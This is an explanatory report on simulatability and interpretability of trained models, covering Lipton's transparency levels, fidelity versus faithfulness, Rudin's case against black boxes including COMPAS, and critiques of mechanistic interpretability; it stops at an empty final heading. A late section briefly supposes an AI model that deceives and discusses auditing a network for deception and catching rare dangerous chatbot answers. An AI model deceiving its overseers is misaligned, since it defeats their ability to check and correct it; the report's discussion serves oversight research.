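# Reducing a Trained AI System to a Short Human-Readable Description, and What Simulatability Means for Trust

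## What it means to describe a trained model and to simulate it

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as a patient's details or the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a risk or a label. Programmers choose the general form of the function. Training then adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters or weights, little by little until the outputs match the examples well. A trained model is the function with the resulting numbers.

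Simulatability is the degree to which a person can work out a model's output for a given input, in reasonable time, from the model itself or from a description of it. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a score from a machine-learned risk assessment. The lawyer may want to check the calculation and argue about how much the score would change if some small fact about the client were different. The lawyer can't do either by hand if the model is a black box, meaning that its workings are too complicated for a person to follow or that its owner keeps them secret.

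A person can have every number in a model without understanding how it works. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. Anyone with a copy can read each weight and inspect each intermediate value. Yet nobody they knew felt able to explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and operations. Researchers have since worked out some of the calculations inside networks, but the subject still starts from this gap between having the numbers and understanding them.

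### Three levels of transparency

When Lipton wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), researchers were calling some models interpretable and others not, mostly without defining the term. The paper divides interpretability into narrower ideas. It uses "transparency" to mean an understanding of how a model works, which can apply to the whole model (simulatability), its parts (decomposability) or its training procedure (algorithmic transparency).

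Simulatability in Lipton's strict sense requires that a person be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. He granted that "reasonable" is a matter of opinion, but thought the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) noted in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that the setting also matters, since someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simpler explanation than someone processing a loan.

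Lipton noticed a further ambiguity in decision trees, which is that whether a tree counts as simulatable depends on whether one measures the size of the model or the work behind one prediction. A decision tree is a branching set of yes-or-no questions, and for any one case a person answers only the questions along a single path. A balanced tree with a million endpoints is therefore huge, but each prediction takes only about twenty answers.

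Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning. For example, a question in a decision tree might pick out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model can have this property and still be too big for a person to work through. Lipton warned against relying on decomposability too heavily, because the meaning of a part can depend on what else is in the model. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk, for instance, may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

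Algorithmic transparency is about training. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution. Deep learning came with no such guarantee. (Humans, Lipton remarked, have none of these forms of transparency.)

No family of models is inherently simulatable. A rule list can have hundreds of rules and a decision tree can be very deep, and Lipton argued that either could then be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

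### A points score and a small network, worked by hand

An invented case makes the comparison concrete. A clinic wants to know which patients will miss an appointment, so that it can phone them beforehand. Its points score has four lines:

- Missed an appointment in the past year: 3 points.
- Booked more than 30 days ahead: 2 points.
- Under 25 years old: 1 point.
- With 4 points or more, expect a missed appointment.

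A 40-year-old patient missed an appointment last year and booked this one 45 days ahead. She gets 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 points, so the clinic phones her. Working this out takes six steps: three checks of her record, two additions and one comparison with 4.

A small neural network could do the same job. Such a network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results together with a constant. Here the inputs are the same three facts, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: *a* for the earlier missed appointment, *b* for the long booking, *c* for being under 25. Three middle units replace any negative total with zero, and a last unit combines them:

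- h₁ = max(0, 1.2a + 0.7b − 0.4c − 0.5)
- h₂ = max(0, −0.8a + 0.9b + 0.6c + 0.3)
- h₃ = max(0, 0.5a − 1.1b + 0.8c + 0.2)
- output = 1.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ − 0.9h₃ − 1.0

For the same patient, h₁ is 1.2 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 1.4 and h₂ is −0.8 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4. The total for h₃ is 0.5 − 1.1 + 0.2 = −0.4, which becomes 0. The output is 2.1 + 0.2 − 1.0 = 1.3. An output above zero means a missed appointment, so the network gives the same prediction as the score. Each of the four units takes three multiplications, three additions and one comparison, for 28 steps, and the three checks of the record bring the total to 31.

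Thirty-one steps take a few minutes with a pencil, so this network is simulatable in Lipton's sense. It is not decomposable, because nobody could say what h₂ stands for or why an earlier missed appointment should push it down. The count also supports Lipton's remark about size, since a points score takes two steps per condition, and one with sixteen conditions therefore takes more work than the network. Slack and colleagues counted more finely, including each lookup of a value in memory. In one of their trees, a path five questions deep took 17 operations and a path ten deep took 32. Based on tests with volunteers, they suspected that people start to struggle somewhere above 100 operations.

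### Outputs, workings and reasons

A description of a model may cover its outputs, the calculation inside it, or the reason for one decision. These are easy to confuse, and a description can be right about one and wrong about another.

For outputs the measure is fidelity, the share of cases in which a description gives the same output as the model it describes. Guidotti and colleagues define it as the accuracy with which a simpler model imitates the black box, taking the black box's answers as the standard, whether or not those answers are true. Suppose the clinic uses the network and offers the points score as a description of it. There are only eight possible patients:

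| Missed before | Booked over 30 days ahead | Under 25 | Points | Score: will miss? | Network output | Network: will miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | no | −1.03 | no |
| no | no | yes | 1 | no | −1.45 | no |
| no | yes | no | 2 | no | −0.10 | no |
| no | yes | yes | 3 | no | −0.10 | no |
| yes | no | no | 3 | no | −0.58 | no |
| yes | no | yes | 4 | yes | −1.85 | no |
| yes | yes | no | 5 | yes | 1.30 | yes |
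| yes | yes | yes | 6 | yes | 0.64 | yes |

The score matches the network in seven rows of eight, a fidelity of 87.5% if the eight kinds of patient are equally common. Raising the threshold from 4 points to 5 makes the match perfect. So does a description of one line: expect a missed appointment from anyone who missed one last year and booked more than 30 days ahead. (With thirty yes-or-no facts there would be over a billion rows, which is why researchers normally estimate fidelity on a sample.)

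The one-line rule leaves out age, which the network uses. Being under 25 lowers the patient's output from 1.30 to 0.64, which isn't enough to reverse the answer in this case. Now suppose a clerk starts entering 0.5 for *b* when the booking date is missing. For a patient who missed an appointment last year, the output becomes 0.44 at age 40 and about −0.61 at age 22. The answer now depends on age, and someone who relied on the rule would have had no warning of that.

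The rule lacks faithfulness, the degree to which a description reflects how the model reaches its output rather than just matching it. Descriptions of real networks can have the same gap. For example, *a geometric calculator*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, describes a module that adds numbers. "It adds" describes the module's output well, but not how the module calculates it. For 6 + 8, the module works out the remainders when the sum is divided by 2, 5, 10 and so on (0, 4 and 4). It represents each remainder as a position on a circle, and the positions together represent the answer.

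Faithfulness is much harder to measure than fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that many tests of faithfulness rest on the unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The clinic's network and the one-line rule violate this assumption because they make the same predictions on all eight rows but reason differently. Low fidelity shows that a description is unfaithful, but a description with high fidelity can still be unfaithful.

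They also distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, though the highlighting has nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They considered perfect faithfulness unattainable because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information, and they proposed grading faithfulness by degree. That argument would not apply to a shorter procedure that is exactly equivalent to the original, if someone could find one.

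The terminology is not standard. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanation tools, uses *fidelity* to mean agreement with the model's underlying mechanisms, which this report calls faithfulness.

Explaining one decision is a narrower task than describing the whole model. "She missed an appointment last year and booked 45 days ahead" explains why one patient got a phone call, but not what happens to the others. Researchers call such explanations local, and an account of the model's whole logic global. Many local explanations are post-hoc, meaning they are produced after training, usually with a second, simpler model. The widely used tool LIME fits a small linear model to the black box's outputs around a single input. Lipton valued such methods because they don't affect the black box's accuracy, but cautioned that they can mislead. For example, a saliency map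 marks the pixels that most affect an image model's output, but changing one pixel may produce a very different map. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and prefers a model that doesn't need a second one to explain it.

### Predicting an output and predicting a change

Researchers use two main tests of whether a person can simulate a model, and *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes both. In forward simulation, the person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In the paper's version of counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. At the clinic, a forward question is whether the 40-year-old goes on the phone list. A counterfactual question is what would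 take her off it, and one right answer is booking within 30 days.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed both tests. They objected that forward simulation is trivial when the explanation gives the answer away, as LIME does by displaying the model's predicted probability. They therefore tested people on cases other than the ones explained. For the counterfactual test, they edited the input themselves and asked people to predict the model's new output, for example if the same patient had booked ten days ahead. Such questions are easier to produce and mark in bulk than open-ended ones, and this is now the usual form. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) runs the test in two phases. The predictor first sees the original input, the model's answer and the edited input, and guesses the new answer. The predictor then guesses again with the explanation added, and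 any improvement is the explanation's contribution.

An explanation may not settle how the model will answer the edited case. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives an example in which a reader can gather from the explanation that the way to decide whether one animal can outlive another is to compare their lifespans. Some annotators thought this told them how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", but others objected that the explanation gave neither animal's lifespan. The paper therefore counts a case only if the explanation logically implies an answer, and defines precision as the share of those cases in which the implied answer matches the model's.

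The meaning of "simulatability" has changed with these tests. Lipton used it for a model whose calculations a person can carry out. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as the degree to which someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. The predictor need not be human, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to stand in for the reader. A black box can do well by this standard even if nobody can follow any step inside it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, which is hard to reconcile with Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighted punctuation. Successful prediction is evidence of fidelity on the cases tested. The more those cases differ from the ones the explanation was based on, the better the chance of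 catching an unfaithful explanation, as the missing booking date did.

### Simulatability or compressibility

AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, have debated online whether simulatability is the right notion. A person who could step through the procedure of a superhuman game player could copy its moves and play as well as it does. By that reasoning, no superhuman player is simulatable, including one that runs on Monte Carlo tree search, a textbook method that tries out many sequences of moves and favours those that turn out well. One participant replied that training might in principle discover a new and radically simple way to play, which a person could follow to reach a superhuman level, but conceded that deep learning doesn't work like this.

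A looser standard, from the original argument, is that a person who studies the algorithm for a few hours and then gives up all notes must be able to operate it with a pen and blank paper, however long that takes. Tree search meets this standard, but a network with millions of weights does not. A critic answered that a person with enough time and paper can simulate any program, so the standard depends on compressibility, and a person can remember tree search because its description is short. The standard's proposer largely accepted this and said that "practically simulatable" would have been a better phrase.

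The critic also qualified the idea of compressibility. The standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, but nobody may be able to find or run that program in a lifetime. A variant called Kt complexity adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, which penalizes slow programs. Another participant objected that networks are already compressible, since the training code, the data and the random starting values determine the weights. The reply was that such a description makes the training transparent but leaves the trained model as obscure as before.

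Neither a short description nor quick simulation implies the other. Tree search can be described briefly but takes very long to run. A person can quickly use the tree with a million endpoints on any one case, though it may have no short description. If simulatability is defined with a time limit, tree search does not qualify, but the tree does, provided the person may consult a written copy of it.

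*Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's account of understanding as compression, in which someone understands a subject better the more they can work out about it from less memorised information. Lillicrap and Kording also thought a compact description necessary for what they would call understanding, and they compared two games to illustrate this. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody knows a compact set of rules for playing Go at the top level, and any short list leaves out rules that carry a great deal of information about how to play better.

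## The view that a model which can be fully described should give way to its description

Cynthia Rudin, of Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that if someone can describe a black box completely, in terms people can follow, people should use the description instead of the black box. Similarly, a player who knows the three rules for tic-tac-toe doesn't need a list of every possible game. If nobody can describe the black box that way, she thinks a partial description is a poor basis for decisions about bail, medical treatment or credit. She was still making this case in 2026.

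*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) says that the benefit of an interpretable model is that it lets people decide whether to trust it, and that it may just as well lead them to distrust it. Rudin's aim is therefore not to make people trust models more.

### The replacement argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour.
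2. If the explanation were completely faithful to what the black box computes, the two would be the same model.
3. People could then use the explanation by itself, and the black box would be unnecessary.
4. Any lesser explanation is wrong about the black box in some cases.
5. A user who can't follow the black box can't tell which cases those are.
6. The user therefore can't trust the explanation, and by extension can't trust the black box.

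Steps 2 and 3 assume that the explanation is short enough to follow. A printout of every weight is completely faithful, but nobody could follow it. The steps also require more than is necessary, because a description can replace a model if it gives the same output for every possible input. The clinic in the earlier example could use the one-line rule to decide which patients to phone, even though the network works differently. The rule and the network may disagree when a booking date is missing, but the clinic would then have to decide what it wants to happen in such cases, which it should do anyway.

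A replacement doesn't always have to copy the black box, as Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. This makes the argument more practical, because short exact copies of complicated models are hard to find. A trained black box is a fixed function, and approximating a complicated fixed function with a simple one will probably lose accuracy. Arrests and loan defaults, however, are noisy, meaning that two people with identical records may go on to do different things. No model can predict such outcomes perfectly, and many different models predict them about equally well. Researchers call the models within a small margin of the best one the Rashomon set. If the set is large, it probably includes some simple models. Rudin therefore recommends looking for a simple model of the data, not of the black box. How often this works is an empirical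 question.

### An explanation that is right 90% of the time

Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases. Suppose a lender uses a black box to make 1,000 yes-or-no loan decisions, 800 of them correct, and gives its staff such an explanation. The split below is invented, but any real case would have the same form.

| | Decisions | Black box right | Explanation right |
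|---|---|---|---|
| The two agree | 900 | 740 | 740 |
| The two disagree | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 780 |

Staff who see both outputs can find the 100 cases where the models disagree, but they can't tell which model is wrong in each, a difficulty that Rudin and colleagues stressed in 2021. In 160 of the other 900 cases both models are wrong, and staff can't detect these errors by comparing the outputs. Staff are worse off if they use only the explanation, for example to tell an applicant what would happen if she paid off a credit card. If such questions resemble the original cases, about one answer in ten would be wrong about the black box, and staff couldn't tell which ones.

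Step 6 is too strong. The black box in the table is right 80% of the time however bad the explanation is, and a lender who has measured this has a reason to rely on it. The step holds only for someone whose trust comes from the explanation. The table also suggests a better argument for Rudin's side. The explanation is right 78% of the time, so the lender could use it instead of the black box and lose two points of accuracy. When the two agree 90% of the time, the gap in accuracy can't exceed ten points.

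### How a stand-in for COMPAS came to use race

An explanation can also match a black box's outputs without using the same variables. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret formula from the company Northpointe that scores US defendants on their risk of committing another crime. It uses 137 variables, and according to the AI Incident Database, race is not one of them.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used records from Broward County, Florida, to test COMPAS for racial bias. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes an equation that reporters fitted to data on 6,172 defendants. The equation estimates a person's chance of a medium or high COMPAS score from race, age, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with no priors, a felony charge and no later offence, the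 published coefficients give a chance of about 18%. For a Black man of the same age with the same record, they give about 26%, which is 45% higher. ProPublica wrote that this test had "isolated the effect of race".

Rudin regards the equation as an explanation model, and objects that such a model can match the scores with a variable that COMPAS never uses. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in these records, so if an equation captures them imperfectly, race can stand in for what it misses. ProPublica also lacked many of COMPAS's inputs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found that the available data covered none of the 12 items on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse. If the answers to those questions differ on average between racial groups, the coefficient for race will absorb part of the difference.

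They then tried to reconstruct part of the formula. Someone with a first arrest and no other risk factors should get the lowest possible score for their age, so the lower edge of a plot of scores against age should show how the COMPAS score depends on age alone. Northpointe's documentation implied that this edge would be a straight line, but it was curved, falling by 0.056 a year up to about age 33 and by only 0.021 a year after 50. After subtracting this curve, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. They admitted that only Northpointe could check their hypotheses.

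Some of this criticism does not apply to what ProPublica did. Rudin and her co-authors say that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age, but ProPublica's table has three age bands. Those bands are still crude enough to treat an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old alike, so race could still stand in for age. The equation also includes later offences, which could not have been inputs to COMPAS. This suggests that ProPublica was comparing similar defendants more than trying to imitate the formula. ProPublica's best-known finding does not depend on the equation. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Rudin does refute the inference that a variable in the equation must also be a variable in COMPAS. By 2021 she and her colleagues described the formula's dependence on race as unclear.

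The same thing happens with models whose workings are open to inspection. Rudin and colleagues compared several models that were right on 72% to 74% of test cases in a credit dataset from the scoring company FICO. Scrambling the figures for how much of their revolving credit people were using raised one model's error measure by 23% but did not change another's. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) likewise describes models that fit equally well but process the data in substantially different ways.

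### Typing errors and missing facts

An explanation gives its users a second model to check. If a result looks odd, the fault may lie in the data, the black box or the explanation. Data errors are common with long questionnaires. In Rudin's example, if clerks mistyped 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one error, compared with 5% of forms with five entries. An explanation that mentions only the main factors would not reveal a mistake in one of the others.

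People also often have relevant information that the model doesn't use. According to Rudin, COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to take it into account themselves. She suspects that many judges don't know this. Those who do still can't work out how far to adjust a score when they can't see what went into it. By contrast, a receptionist using the clinic's points score can see that it doesn't count a broken leg, and can phone a patient who broke one yesterday whatever the total.

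### When part of a description is enough

Step 4 equates an incomplete explanation with a wrong one. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. The lender can check this by rerunning the black box with the lower figure, so the statement can be exactly right while leaving out almost everything about the model. A partial description can also expose a fault. Rudin mentions a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which identified the type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's health. She accepts that an explained black box would also have revealed this.

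Rudin replies that a lender doesn't know which true statement will help a loan applicant. One applicant may find it easiest to cut her debt by $5,000 and increase her savings by half, while another may find it easiest to get a job that pays $500 more a week. It depends on how hard each change is for the applicant, which the lender can't see and which may change as the applicant tries. Rudin would also like people to call partial accounts "summaries of predictions" or "trends", so that nobody mistakes them for the model's workings.

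Her better reply is that an interpretable model can provide equally short reasons that are guaranteed to be accurate. A lender might refuse anyone who meets at least one condition on a list, such as having four bad past trades, or having a recent delinquency together with a high percentage of delinquent trades. The list might run to several pages, but a rejected applicant needs to see only one condition that she met, because that condition is enough for refusal whatever else is in her file. This reply works only if such a model exists and predicts well enough. Otherwise, the objection stands, and a partial description that someone has checked is worth having.

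### Using a black box to find its replacement

People may need a black box to discover what a simple model should contain. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), an account of a talk Rudin gave to that professional society, has an example from her own work. Her team studied a widely used black box that predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms years in advance. They found that it relied heavily on asymmetry between the left and right breasts, which researchers had not previously recognised as a predictive sign. The team then built a much simpler model around asymmetry that performed nearly as well. Without the black box, they might never have thought to look for asymmetry.

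Her methods for building decision trees can use black boxes too. Considering every possible question at every branch takes far too long. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Rudin, Barnett and colleagues, describes a shortcut, which is to train a black box made of many trees and then search only among the questions those trees ask. The slides also report a tree for the FICO data with seven endpoints that took about eight seconds to find and was right 72% of the time, compared with 73% for the best black box. Distillation, which trains a simple model to copy a complicated one, requires the complicated model first.

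Rudin can accept all this. She accepts black boxes as research tools, for instance to find out what accuracy is achievable, but objects to them as the final product. Once the asymmetry model exists, a hospital doesn't need the black box that inspired it. She also argues that if a pattern is strong enough to improve a black box's predictions, an interpretable model might find it too. The mammogram case supports this only weakly, since a black box led her team to the pattern. But the objection shows only that researchers may need black boxes, possibly repeatedly as equipment and patients change. It gives no reason to use one on patients when an equally good simple model is available.

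### Descriptions that borrow the reader's concepts

Suppose someone describes a social media feed by saying that it ranks political posts first. A reader can predict from this that a post about an election will appear above a recipe. But no engineer could install the sentence in place of the ranking system. A program would need some procedure for recognising political posts, and the sentence doesn't contain one. Readers supply it from what they already know about politics, which is why the description can be so short. Step 2 therefore fails for descriptions like this. A person might use the sentence to predict the order of every pair of posts that matters to them, and it would still not be a model that a computer could run. (A large language model could decide which posts are political, but that would bring back a black box.)

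Rudin doesn't discuss this example, but her argument suggests the reply that the sentence is incomplete and that mistakes are likely in what it leaves out. The reader and the system may differ on whether a post on vaccines is political, and the reader will not know when they do, which is the problem in steps 4 and 5.

She could add that engineers can build the concept into the model. Her group has done something like this for images, with a network that learns during training which parts of the pictures are typical of each kind of bird, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then scores how closely parts of a new picture resemble these prototypes and adds up the weighted scores. The network actually calculates its answer from these comparisons, and Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. A feed could similarly compare each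 post with typical political posts and then apply a one-line sorting rule.

That would be easier to inspect, but a trained network would still judge the resemblances, and a person couldn't do that step by hand. Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully from partially interpretable models, and they generally prefer fully interpretable ones for tables of data. The replacement argument is strongest for such data because the inputs are already things like age or number of past offences. A clerk or a computer can apply "more than three prior offences" without another model. With text and images, the replacement must also include a way of recognising the concept, and that may be most of the original system.

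### The proposed rule and the burden of proof

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. She puts the burden on the organisations that make and sell black boxes. If an equally accurate interpretable model turned out to exist, the seller would be accountable, perhaps for something like false advertising. She also proposes a weaker rule, that anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

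Later versions of her argument include exceptions. In 2021 she and her colleagues excluded low-stakes uses such as advertising. The 2024 paper makes interpretable models the default for many high-stakes decisions, but allows black boxes when they are always right, when the task needs no reasons (such as marking out regions in a medical scan), or when nobody has a practical way to build an interpretable model.

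Failing to find a simple model doesn't prove that none exists, so in practice a seller would have to document a serious search. In the search Rudin and colleagues describe, the analyst first measures how well black boxes do, then tries to match them with interpretable methods from the 2020s. They suggest starting with a generalized additive model that uses few variables, and list decision trees, points scores and additive models with pairs of variables among the alternatives. The age of the methods matters because a seller who would prefer the search to fail could choose an old one. On one standard test problem in the 2021 survey, a method from 1984 produced a tree with 16 endpoints that was right on 69% of test cases, while a newer method got 73% with nine endpoints.

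Rudin doesn't define "the same level of performance" numerically. The seven-endpoint tree for the FICO data came within a point of the best black box, and the asymmetry model did "nearly as well" as the model it was meant to replace. Whether these count as equal depends on how serious a mistake would be, so a regulator would have to set the margin separately for lending and cancer screening.

The rule would also reduce what companies can earn from secret models, and Rudin concedes that some might then not develop them. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. She warns that the rule could keep companies out of work that benefits society if it is applied too broadly.

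A challenger has an easier task than a seller because the challenger needs only one good simple model. Rudin offers a three-rule model as an alternative to COMPAS and reports that it is equally accurate. But her group could build and test it only because the Florida data were public, and ProPublica had chosen Broward County partly for the state's strong open-records laws. If only the seller has the data, outsiders can't build and test a competing model, and the rule would work only if a regulator could run the comparison itself or make the seller share the data.

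## The view that large models cannot be shortened and should be trusted on test results

Rudin argues that if a large model has a short, complete description, nobody needs the model. Other researchers accept this, but they are confident that people need the large models that recognise images and write text, so they conclude that these models have no short, complete description. Anyone who uses such a model then needs another reason to trust it, and the obvious candidate is its record in tests. One can accept that these models have no such description without accepting that they should be trusted on their test results.

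### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, criticise mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a trained network's weights and internal activity what algorithms it runs. In their view, researchers in this field want a description of a huge model that is highly detailed yet short enough for a person to grasp, ideally within short-term memory. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could reduce its behaviour to less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone did, they add, it might suggest that engineers could make the model vastly more efficient and that it never needed to be so complex.

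A terabyte is a trillion bytes and a kilobyte is a thousand, so the paragraph would have to be a billion times shorter than the model. Weights commonly take two bytes each, so a terabyte holds about 500 billion of them. A kilobyte of English is about 160 words, or 1,000 characters, and each character would have to account for about 500 million weights.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar point in a 2018 interview that the essay quotes. His example was a network that decides whether an image contains a pedestrian. He said that if any simple rules could do that, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

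Hendrycks and Hiscott reverse the replacement argument by assuming that people need the model and inferring that it has no short, complete description. They disagree with Rudin about whether people need the large model, and the answer can vary by task. Rudin's best cases are tables of data about noisy events, while Hinton was talking about images. Three rules may well be able to replace COMPAS, even if they can't replace a pedestrian detector.

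The main evidence that images and text require large models is that nobody has managed without them. Programmers tried for decades to write rules for recognising objects, and trained networks then did far better. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the statistician Leo Breiman, who argued in 2001 that opaque models are more powerful than neat formulas. The programmers' decades of failure are better evidence than one seller's search for a simple credit model, but they show only that people couldn't write a compact program by hand, not that none exists.

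The argument also applies only to descriptions that could replace the model. A person given the three-word description "It detects pedestrians" can predict a good detector's answer for nearly every photograph. As with the social media feed that ranks political posts first, the reader supplies most of the procedure from existing knowledge, which a one-kilobyte limit on the text does not restrict.

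### What the size of a file shows

The size of a file is only an upper limit on how much there is to describe. A list of every possible game of tic-tac-toe, with one digit per move, would take about two megabytes. The three rules that keep a player from losing take perhaps 200 characters, so the list is about 10,000 times longer.

Something similar may be true of weights. Engineers can often delete many of them (called pruning) with little effect, and can store the rest at lower precision. Deleting half the weights and storing each of the others in four bits instead of 16 would shrink a terabyte to 125 gigabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves observe that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers. They take this to show that a network's organisation matters more than its individual parts, but it also suggests that a good deal of the full file is redundant.

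Even so, 125 gigabytes is 125 million times the size of the paragraph. Reductions of this kind show that file size is a poor measure of what a model has learned, but they don't make a short description feasible.

The number of facts a model has learned limits how short its description can be more firmly than its number of weights does. One bit can record the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose a model can correctly output whether each of 10,000 obscure historical figures died in an even-numbered year. The answers follow no pattern, so a description needs about 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, to reproduce them all, unless the reader already knows the dates. Large language models have learned far more facts than that, so a paragraph cannot describe one completely, however small engineers make the model's file.

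This limit applies to the facts a model stores, but the procedure for using them could still be short. For example, the instructions for finding an entry in a many-volume encyclopedia fit on one line. Nobody can tell from a language model's size whether its facts and procedure can be separated in this way.

### Long manuals and narrow audits

A description can be longer than a paragraph if a machine is going to read it. In one online discussion among alignment researchers, a sceptic suggested that we should perhaps expect a ten-terabyte model to need a "manual" of about ten terabytes. The other researcher found this reasonable and proposed that AI systems do most of the work. The sceptic thought the plan plausible, but wanted people to acknowledge that a description can be short relative to the model and still be enormous.

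Under the plan, people would no longer be expected to simulate the model themselves. Someone who asks an AI system to read the manual has to trust that system's account of it. If they trust it because of its test results, they have the same problem with a second model.

How much of the manual anyone needs depends on the purpose. The same researcher guessed that an audit for deception might require explaining only 0.0001% of the network, enough to detect when the parts responsible for deception are active. Methods that hold up under further training might require understanding almost all of it. These percentages are only illustrative. For a ten-terabyte model, 0.0001% is ten megabytes, or roughly 4,000 pages of text, which a team could study but nobody could simulate by hand.

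An auditor also has to know that the rest of the network doesn't produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism. This is hard to establish because explanations of a model's internal workings are often incomplete, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) acknowledges. A narrow audit can therefore find deception more easily than it can rule it out.

### Rare cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott's other main objection to short descriptions is that compression loses edge cases, the unusual inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer. They think much of a model's complexity handles these inputs, and that the risks often arise there. They quote Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who warned that explaining leads learners to look for general patterns and so overlook exceptions.

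Suppose a chatbot answers a million requests a day and gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000, or 100 a day. A description that says the chatbot always gives safe answers would be right about 999,900 of the million, a fidelity of 99.99%, but would miss all 100 dangerous answers.

This counts against descriptions that aim for a high average match. An auditor could instead describe only the rare cases, or give them extra weight when measuring fidelity. The description would then be longer, because exceptions with nothing in common need separate entries.

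Rare cases are a problem for random testing as well as for short descriptions, so they don't by themselves justify relying on a good average score instead. A tester who samples the chatbot's requests at random needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. If the failure occurs once in ten million requests, the number rises to 30 million. The tester must also recognise the failure when it appears. Testers can improve the odds by searching for inputs that cause failures, but they need some idea of where to look, which a partial description of the model might give them.

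### Running a system to find out what it does

Some critics of interpretability argue that some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no simplified model can predict what they will do and the only way to find out is to run them. An astronomer can predict the Earth's position far into the future without calculating every position in between. Some ecologists think there is no such shortcut for ecosystems, and the critics expect the same of advanced AI systems that act in the world.

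A number puzzle illustrates the idea. You start with a whole number, halve it if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one, repeating until you reach 1. This takes 10 steps from 26 and 18 from 28, but 111 from 27. Nobody knows a general formula for the number of steps, so people find it by working through them.

Irreducibility, where it exists, rules out quick simulation but not a short description. The whole procedure of Monte Carlo tree search, for example, fits in three sentences. The argument from irreducibility therefore doesn't support the claim that large models can't be shortened, although the two often appear together.

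No one has shown that AI systems are irreducible. The argument that they are rests mainly on their resemblance to ecosystems and brains. A single pass through a network takes a fixed number of calculations, and the difficulty arises when a system acts repeatedly and its surroundings respond each time.

Rough predictions may still be possible. Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, and an ecologist may be able to predict the mix of species in a forest without knowing which tree will fill a particular gap. Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to study AI models in this way, starting from large-scale properties. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and then amplify or suppress them, for example to make a model more honest. They don't propose to rely on tests of behaviour alone.

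If the only way to predict a system is to run it, tests become the main source of evidence. But by the same argument, a test must run the system in the exact environment where people will use it. A laboratory test doesn't fully reproduce that environment, so irreducibility weakens the case for most tests as well as for descriptions.

### Medicines that work by unknown mechanisms

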